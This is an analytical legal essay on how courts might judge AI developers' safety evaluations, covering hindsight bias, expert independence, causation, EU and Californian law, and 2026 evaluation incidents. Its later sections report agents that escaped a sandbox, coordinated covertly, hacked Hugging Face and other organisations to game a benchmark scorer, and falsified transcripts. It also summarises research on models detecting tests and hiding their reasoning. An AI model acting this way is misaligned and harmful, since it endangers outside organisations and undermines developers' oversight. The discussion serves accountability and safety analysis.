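A court should judge a developer on what it could have known at the time. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after a hospital injected them with anaesthetic that disinfectant had contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass container. Nobody knew of that danger at the time of the operations in 1947. Lord Denning said the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles" and found the hospital not negligent.

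People find this instruction very hard to follow. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter. Without an operator, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a $1 million flood. The students learned that the precaution was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This threshold comes from applying Judge Hand's formula for negligence to these figures.

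One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city should have hired the operator. Of the 25 students at the hearing, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one.

The judge had also warned roughly half the students in the trial group that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. The warning made little difference. Of the students who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

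This was a small study, and the students decided alone, without a jury's discussion or any instruction on the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the trial setting may have encouraged students to look for someone to blame. The experiment also does not show which group estimated the risk correctly, because people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet. But later studies have found the same bias, including in judges, and it seems to grow with the severity of the harm.

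An AI evaluation can therefore look reasonable on the day of release and grossly careless after an attack. Jurors who know that a model helped to shut down a power grid will read an odd line in a test transcript as an obvious warning, although the testers may have seen hundreds of odd lines that meant nothing. Most negligence claims start with harm, so whoever judges the developer will nearly always know that harm occurred, as the students at the trial did.

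Outcome bias, which leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless, makes this worse. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, distinguishes it from hindsight bias, which makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was. A dated record of what the developer expected would help with hindsight bias but would do less about outcome bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting a trial so that jurors decide on negligence before they learn the outcome, and using verdict forms that make jurors write down alternative outcomes. Splitting a trial is hard because jurors will usually guess that something went wrong. A court could instead give outside evaluators the files that existed on release day for several models, without saying which one later caused harm, and ask them to grade each safety case. This too would work badly after a famous disaster, because there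 are few frontier models and specialists would recognise the one involved.

The most reliable protection against hindsight bias is a judgement made before the harm. If an outside reviewer graded the safety case at release, a court would have at least one opinion that the disaster could not have influenced, though that opinion could still be wrong for other reasons.

### Can the experts be independent?

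Courts usually hear experts on technical questions. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this may work less well for frontier AI, because many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers. A developer's employees are unlikely to testify against it, and outsiders may be reluctant too if they rely on it for access to models or hope to work there later.

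METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that these ties can exist without anyone behaving badly. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A court should take that warning seriously if a developer cites such a report as independent proof of safety.

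**Court-appointed experts** avoid the problem of each side choosing a witness who agrees with it. American federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706, although they seldom do. In 1996 the judge handling thousands of claims over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not show that implants caused the diseases at issue. A similar panel could examine a model that a developer would never show to a claimant's expert. But the judge would have to find experts without ties to any major developer, and jurors may simply adopt the panel's view. If evaluators are divided, the choice of panel members could then decide the case. English courts can take the milder step of making the two sides' experts meet and list what they agree on.

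**Specialist tribunals** would include experts among the people who decide. In Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, a legally qualified chair sits with two other members, who can be economists or accountants. Unlike a jury, a tribunal for AI would learn from each case and publish its reasons, and its decisions would gradually make words like "adequate" more precise. It might hear very few cases, though, and its technical members would come from the same small pool of experts. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. A federal AI tribunal that fined developers for misleading safety claims would face the same constitutional objection.

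**Accredited auditors**, such as those that Illinois will require, can compare several companies' work and see a safety case while there is still time to correct it. However, a developer normally chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for this problem with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. When they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. This is strong evidence for letting a regulator assign AI auditors, though a pollution reading is much easier to check than a judgement about elicitation.

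Auditors may also escape liability to the people their mistakes harm. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a ship classification society let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs, and the ship sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty of care. A legislature that relies on AI auditors should specify who can sue them.

**A regulator's own staff** do not depend on a developer for fees and can demand access to evidence instead of negotiating for it. Australia has chosen this approach. According to Information Age, its government announced plans in November 2026 for an AI safety regulator that could seek significant penalties, while the AI Safety Institute, part of a government department, would assess the models. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes the magazine, asked where the qualified testers would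 come from. Developers can pay far more than governments, so a regulator may lose its best people to the companies they assess. Officials also answer to ministers, who may want to attract investment from those companies. An agency that investigates a developer should not also have the final word on whether the developer was at fault.

The best choice depends on the penalty. For a moderate fine or an order to repair a safety case, the regulator's staff could decide, with a right of appeal to a specialist tribunal where the constitution allows one. For damages, a court-appointed expert could answer narrow technical questions, such as what success rate the test results support, and leave the jury to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. In England and the United States, a jury will normally decide a serious criminal charge after hearing the experts.

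## How can a failure be proved when a model's workings are opaque?

A frontier model consists of billions of numbers or more, and even its developer usually cannot explain why they produced a particular harmful action. This is less of an obstacle in court than it sounds. A claimant who blames a negligent evaluation for an injury has to prove that the developer's process was deficient, that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, and that the deficiency caused the injury. The developer's records can often prove the first two. Causation is harder to prove because it depends on what would have happened if the developer had tested properly.

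Legal scholars disagree about how much opacity matters. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, expected costly disputes over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks such fears are probably overblown. Courts assessing a car's design look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the overall death rate, just as they assess a driver's mistake without requiring anyone to explain what happened in the driver's brain.

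### What a developer's records can prove

An investigator can prove that a testing process was deficient by comparing what the staff planned with what they did. The safety framework lists the planned tests, the logs show which ones the team ran and on which version of the model, and the approval record shows who accepted the results and when.

The lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, relies on this kind of evidence. His family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A court could settle most of this dispute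 from calendars, test results and testimony, without knowing how GPT-4o works.

The main obstacle to proving a failure is that the developer holds nearly all the documents. An employee who reports a problem can tell outsiders which documents to ask for. Other companies may also have some of the records. For example, one complaint alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

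Proving what a developer knew is a little harder. A message in which an engineer warns a manager about a broken test is direct proof that both knew about it. A claimant can show that the developer should have known by using results from the developer's previous model, published research or a warning from an outside tester.

An update to GPT-4o shows how ambiguous a warning can be. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. The company went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good, and it had no release test for flattery.

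A claimant could cite the testers' remarks to show that OpenAI should have investigated further. But the remarks would be weak evidence that anyone knew of a serious danger, because thousands of similar ones probably turn out not to matter. A court would need to see how the company normally handled such remarks.

If an AI monitor flags an alarming transcript, but the alert stays in a queue of 10,000 and no employee opens it, a claimant would struggle to show that the company actually knew about the transcript. The alert is better evidence that the company should have known, unless nearly all the other alerts were false alarms and the team had a sensible way of choosing which to read. No court appears to have decided this question.

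### Why the model is a poor witness

Evidence from the model itself is less dependable than evidence from the people who built it, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that changes in the server's load slightly altered the arithmetic. The researchers could remove this variation, but commercial chatbots usually run with some randomness anyway.

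An expert who repeats a victim's prompt and receives a harmless reply has proved very little. If the model gives the harmful reply once in 500 attempts, an expert who tries 100 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. The expert needs the original transcript to show what the model told the victim, and many repeats to estimate how often it gives that reply.

Experts can repeat a test only if the developer has kept the right version of the model. The flawed GPT-4o update was in general use for only a few days, and companies often change a model's instructions, tools and filters without giving it a new name. By the time a case reaches an expert, the system that caused the harm may no longer exist.

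Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%.

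But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

This result could help either side in court. The developer can argue that even a competent evaluation would have missed the danger, because the model would have behaved well during it. The claimant can answer that developers have known about this problem since at least 2025, so a careful developer would not have relied on good behaviour in tests. That answer supports a finding of negligence but does not show that a better test would have found the danger.

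The reasoning that a model writes before it answers may not show why it gave that answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in connection with GPT-6 Astra that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to a model's behaviour.

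A court should therefore not treat a model's written reasoning as proof of why it acted, and reasoning that shows no bad intention proves little. The reasoning can still be strong evidence against the developer's staff. If a model wrote before release that it planned to leave its test environment, and an engineer read that, the engineer had a warning, whether or not the text described the real cause of the model's later actions.

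### Would a better test have prevented the harm?

To prove causation, the claimant has to show that a competent evaluation would have found the danger, that the developer would then have acted, and that its action would have prevented this particular injury. Suppose the evidence makes these steps 80%, 75% and 70% likely, each assuming that the previous ones happened. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 42%, so the claimant fails on the balance of probabilities.

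If the developer has kept the model, a court can test whether a competent evaluation would have found the danger. It could give several outside teams the model and the tools and research available at the time of release, without telling them what went wrong. If eight out of ten teams found the danger, that would support an estimate of about 80% for the chance that a competent evaluation would have found it. The teams may still do better than the original testers could have, because they will guess that there is something to find.

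Whether the developer would have acted on a bad result is a question about people rather than the model's workings. A framework that bars release above a certain score is good evidence that a bad result would have stopped the release, especially if the developer has delayed other models for that reason. A reckless developer could try to use its own record as a defence, arguing that it would have ignored the result and released the model anyway.

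English law answers that argument in *Bolitho*, the case of the boy whom no doctor came to see. The House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by saying that it would have committed another breach of duty later. If any reasonable developer would have acted on the result, the court can treat that step as proved. In the example above, this raises the claimant's chance from 42% to 56%, which is enough to win.

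The remaining step is to prove that acting on the test result would have prevented the injury. This becomes harder as dangerous abilities spread. If three rival models could have helped the same hacker, withdrawing one might have changed nothing. Or the developer might have responded to the bad result by adding a filter that the hacker would have got past.

Several parties may also have shaped the system. Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph that maps how the developer, the companies that adapted or deployed the model, and the user each influenced the outcome. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for a market report, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. A graph would help a court organise evidence about who made which choice, but it could not show what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

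### How courts relax the proof of causation

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that the missing-test problem is a reason to make developers liable without proof of negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that American courts already lower the requirements when ordinary rules would cause a whole class of deserving claimants to lose. For example, when a company fails to warn about a danger, courts often presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning, because it is hard to prove what someone would have done.

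*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) involved a similar difficulty. A Navy hospital mistakenly prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug, and the patient developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the overdose had caused the disease, since the correct dose might have done the same. The appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it increases the risk of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident happens, a court can infer that the negligence caused it.

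If courts applied this rule to AI, a claimant could argue that developers test whether a model can help with cyberattacks because skipping the test makes such attacks more likely. Evidence that the model helped with a cyberattack would then be enough for a jury to infer causation. Ramakrishnan concedes that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to claimants, but finds the same tendency throughout negligence law, where a claimant who proves very serious negligence can usually expect some leniency on causation.

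*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is an even closer comparison. A father and his young son drowned in a California motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. The state's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof to the motel, which had to show that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved the victims and would have been a witness. Similarly, a developer that skips a test removes a safeguard and leaves no evidence of what the test would have shown.

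The comparison with a lifeguard is limited because people know roughly what a lifeguard can do, while an evaluation may have little chance of finding a rare fault. If the missing test would have caught the danger only one time in ten, shifting the burden of proof to the developer would usually make it pay for harm that proper testing would not have prevented.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

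The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, whether or not they were negligent. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market on or after that date. It can also cover an older AI system that the developer later substantially modifies, since the modified system then counts as newly supplied, according to DataGuidance, a regulatory research service.

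The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the material to be presented in an understandable form, so a developer could not simply hand over raw logs.

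The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it should
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

A claimant might argue that the AI Act's duty to evaluate a model is one of the mandatory safety requirements, so a bad evaluation could count directly as evidence of a defect. It is uncertain whether courts will agree, since the duty concerns how the provider works rather than how safe the product has to be.

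If there is a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. DataGuidance points to a recital (explanatory text before the articles) under which claimants can show this difficulty without explaining an AI system's specific characteristics.

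Suppose a chatbot tells a user with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine, and the user is injured in a seizure. The user could argue that the advice was an obvious malfunction and that a seizure is a typical result. The company could rebut either presumption, for instance by showing that the user had already stopped taking the medicine.

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer whose model passed every test would probably use this defence. But under a recital, as reproduced by Lexaris, the standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not the company's own. If an academic paper had described a test that would have found the defect, it would not matter that the developer had never read it. The defence also becomes harder to prove over time if the model stays on the developer's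 servers, because the manufacturer must show that the defect was undiscoverable throughout the period in which it controlled the product.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. A company whose servers a model has broken into has to rely on other law. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity.

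National differences will matter too, although the directive is supposed to prevent most of them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the summer, reports that Finland excludes the defence based on scientific knowledge. It adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the difficulty a claimant must show. Only three of the 27 member states had finished their legislation by that summer.

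Germany's law, published in October, will also let courts order disclosure from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These could include an outside organisation that tested a model, though third parties may refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. If a third party does not comply, the court does not presume a defect, because the manufacturer is not to blame.

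These presumptions do not help someone suing a developer for negligence. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output, but it dropped the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

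Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree that Italy adopted on its own, in force since 30 September 2026, which gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation. In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Its final report is due in late 2027, so no new law is likely soon.

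### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar shortcut for American negligence law. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury should be allowed to find the developer negligent without further proof of what the developer did wrong. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or as behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people.

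The proposal builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that normally results from negligence. Many states have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction. The proposal would particularly help claimants who can't find an independent expert. A judge could go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful.

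How strongly a malfunction suggests careless testing depends on how much carelessness raises the malfunction rate and how much use goes to careless developers' models, and nobody has either number. Suppose that careless testing makes a certain malfunction ten times as likely. If careless developers account for half of all use, about 91% of these malfunctions come from their models. If they account for only 5% of use, that share falls to about 34%, and most of the malfunctions come from careful companies' models. Even a well-tested model will occasionally fail badly if it holds billions of conversations.

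The doctrine is still reasonable because the jury would be allowed, but not required, to infer negligence, and the developer could answer with its test records, which would reward companies for keeping good ones. But it would do little about misuse, because a model that writes harmful code when a criminal asks for it may be working as designed. It would not prove causation either. If a user was already suicidal, the family would still have to show that the chatbot's encouragement made a difference.

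### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from a law known as AB 316 and appears in *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The bill's author intended it to ensure accountability when AI causes harm, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

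The law is narrower than that aim suggests, because it expressly allows defendants to present evidence about foreseeability, other people's fault and causation. A developer can't deny responsibility on the grounds that the model attacked a hospital on its own, but it can still argue that no test available at the time would have revealed the danger, that the hospital's own staff had switched off the safeguards, or that the attack did not cause the patient's death.

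AB 316 may have only a modest practical effect. Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried to argue that the system, not the company, caused the harm. But Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer answered a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers have argued that they took reasonable precautions. AB 316 still allows that defence and does not change what the claimant has to prove.

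### Duties to keep records

Disclosure orders and presumptions work better if the evidence still exists. American companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company loses electronic records after that point, a federal judge can tell jurors to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes its test logs after 30 days, long before anyone is hurt, usually hasn't broken these rules.

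A statutory duty to keep records can start earlier. Under California's SB 53, a developer that blacks out parts of a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, but the act has no general rule about keeping test logs. The European code of practice goes further and calls for signatories to keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for ten years after a model's release. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the EU has postponed the duties for those systems until December 2027 or later.

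Since outputs are hard to reproduce, a good rule would require the developer to keep the exact version of the model it released, its instructions and filters, the raw results of every safety test, and the names of those who approved them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which costs less than $100 a month to store. Running an old model again costs more, and the developer has to protect every stored copy from theft. Anthropic promised in 2025, for other reasons, to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

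Keeping users' conversations is more controversial. In 2025 a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those users had deleted, and the company objected that this violated users' privacy. A rule covering only internal tests and conversations flagged by monitors would preserve most of the useful evidence while intruding less on privacy.

Record-keeping can also distort how companies release models. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what a hacker did with it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims often cannot prove which model the hacker used. The riskier form of release therefore leaves less evidence of causation. A duty to keep logs does not solve this, because the developer never receives the information.

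### Which of these tools work in a criminal trial?

Courts limit presumptions far more in criminal cases than in civil ones, because a presumption could send a defendant to prison for something nobody proved, rather than only moving money from one party to the other.

| Tool | Civil claim | Criminal trial |
|---|---|---|
| Company records and staff testimony | Yes | Yes |
| The directive's disclosure orders | Yes, for injured individuals | No, but prosecutors have search warrants and subpoenas |
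| Presumption of defect or causation | Yes, unless the developer rebuts it | Generally not for an element of the crime |
| Malfunction doctrine | Proposed | Only as circumstantial evidence |
| AB 316 | Yes, in California | No |
| Developer must prove its precautions | Sometimes | Sometimes, if a statute says so |
| Duty to keep records | Yes, as evidence of carelessness | Yes, if a statute makes the breach an offence |

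Prosecutors can obtain documents more easily than claimants can. Companies in the United States have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer cannot refuse to hand over its test logs on the ground that they would incriminate it.

Prosecutors are in a weaker position on everything else. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) it overturned a conviction because the judge had told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. A judge may let jurors draw a rational inference but may not require it. A jury could therefore treat a model's escape as evidence that the developer was careless, alongside the other evidence.

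Criminal courts would probably not accept the relaxed rules on causation. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that the defendant had sold him. Medical experts said the heroin had contributed to his death, but could not say that he would have lived without it. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a sentence that depended on the heroin having caused his death. A prosecutor whose expert could say only that better testing might have prevented an attack would face the same problem.

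Legislatures have more freedom to make defendants prove defences. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make the defendant prove a defence that did not contradict any element of the crime. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) that presumptions against a defendant are acceptable within reasonable limits. British safety law already makes companies prove that they took every reasonably practicable precaution, and failure-to-prevent offences work similarly. An AI statute could put the same burden on the developer, who knows far better than the prosecutor what precautions it took.

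Like British health and safety law, the Italian decree avoids the problem of causation by punishing the creation of danger. Its new crime covers people who omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system and thereby endanger life or safety. The prosecutor must prove the omission and the danger, but not that a better system would have saved a particular victim. The offence may have little effect before December 2027, when the first of the postponed EU duties begin. It also depends on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so a general-purpose model is not covered merely because it is powerful.

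## Would the evaluation failures of 2026 have met any of these standards?

By mid-November, no court had found a developer liable for any of the 2026 incidents. The best-documented incident is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools). On the published facts, OpenAI was probably negligent and may have been grossly negligent. Showing that it was reckless would require evidence of what its staff knew. Anthropic's incidents are harder to judge because fewer details are public.

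### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could exploit software flaws. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses in its products and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet.

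*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran code in 41 places on the company's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

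Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's report also sets out how many chances the company had to intervene.

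| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet and used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face | A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of a shared internal service | Investigated an alert and traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
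| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Started new ExploitGym runs | Had allowed cyber evaluations to resume |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the evaluation and recognised its link to Hugging Face |

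OpenAI took about nine days from the first break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

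### Anthropic and the other incidents

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

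OpenAI has since admitted more incidents. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists three: agents hijacked a German wiki as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government. OpenAI acknowledged the Medicare break-in only after the Hugging Face attack. Late notification can be a separate fault, because an organisation unaware of a break-in cannot change its passwords or warn the people whose data it holds.

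The agents used the wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This happened in the spring, but OpenAI confirmed it only on 5 September, after outside researchers had found the posts.

According to California, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

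### Did state law require a report?

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, although New York's act is not yet in force. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack.

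The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divide it into elements, all of which must be present:

- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

They thought the second element was arguably present because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They doubted the first because nobody outside OpenAI knew in July whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

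Later findings make deception easier to argue. Wijk and colleagues reported in August that agents had researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and OpenAI says it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. It also says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. A court would have to decide whether an automatic scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

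Catastrophic risk is still the hardest element to prove. Arnold and Llerena point to the limited financial damage and the lack of physical injury. But OpenAI itself called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization" and warned that criminals would copy the method. A regulator could quote that warning but would still have to connect the attack to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

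The argument for a duty to report is weaker for Anthropic. If a wrong setting gave the model access to a real organisation, the model may not have had to deceive anyone to gain it.

In practice, the answer was clearer under European law. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI also reported the German wiki incident, but the European Commission would not say when it received that report. The date matters because Article 55 of the AI Act requires such reports without undue delay.

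### Ordinary negligence

A claimant such as Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI should have foreseen an attack on an outsider and that reasonable care would have prevented it. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. California's attorney general calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

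The attorney general has the better argument on foreseeability, at least for the period after 5 July. A defendant generally has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. By that date, OpenAI's staff had found that agents in this evaluation had taken over an internal service. The agents had also misused Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI may have learned that only from its later investigation.

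OpenAI's best defence is that the agents found software flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it discovered in early July and reported them to the software's maker, but the agents then found others. A company is not negligent just because a skilled attacker beats its defences. But OpenAI was running the test to learn how good these models were at finding such flaws, so it had to allow for them finding one in the sandbox.

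The claimant also has good evidence on causation. OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. American courts generally do not let a claimant use later improvements to prove negligence, but they can allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was. Keeping the evaluation closed after 5 July would also have prevented this attack, because the agents that carried it out came from runs that started on or after 7 July. But if OpenAI had later restarted the evaluation with the same sandbox, a similar attack might have happened then.

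Hugging Face's own conduct could reduce the damages. The agents exploited two flaws in its software and used credentials its users had left exposed. Its losses may also be modest, since it said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking benchmarks.

The question would be easier to settle if we knew what the team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May told its colleagues, why on-call staff let the June run continue, and what OpenAI checked before it restarted the tests.

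Anthropic's misconfiguration itself suggests ordinary negligence. Checking that a hacking test cannot reach real targets is a very small burden compared with the damage it can prevent. Careful companies make configuration mistakes too, so a court would ask whether a second person checked the settings and how the mistake got through. It would also ask when Anthropic first saw signs of a breach. If staff noticed the problem in April and the tests carried on, the later breaches would be much harder to excuse.

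### Gross negligence

OpenAI took more than the "scant care" in California's test. It had a sandbox, monitoring tools and staff on call, and it shut down the compromised service the day it discovered the takeover.

A claimant would therefore have to argue, under the other half of the test, that restarting the evaluation was an extreme departure from ordinary care. OpenAI restarted this dangerous evaluation two days after finding that its agents had taken administrator control of a system. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the message board through which the agents had been working together, or its significance. The advice to let the June run continue makes the restart look worse.

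OpenAI would answer that no recognised standard specified how long to wait before restarting or how to contain hundreds of cooperating agents. It could call witnesses from other developers that had similar escapes. This argument is reasonable for the design of the sandbox but weaker for the decision to restart, because a jury can decide without a technical standard whether a company should understand a break-in before it runs the same test again.

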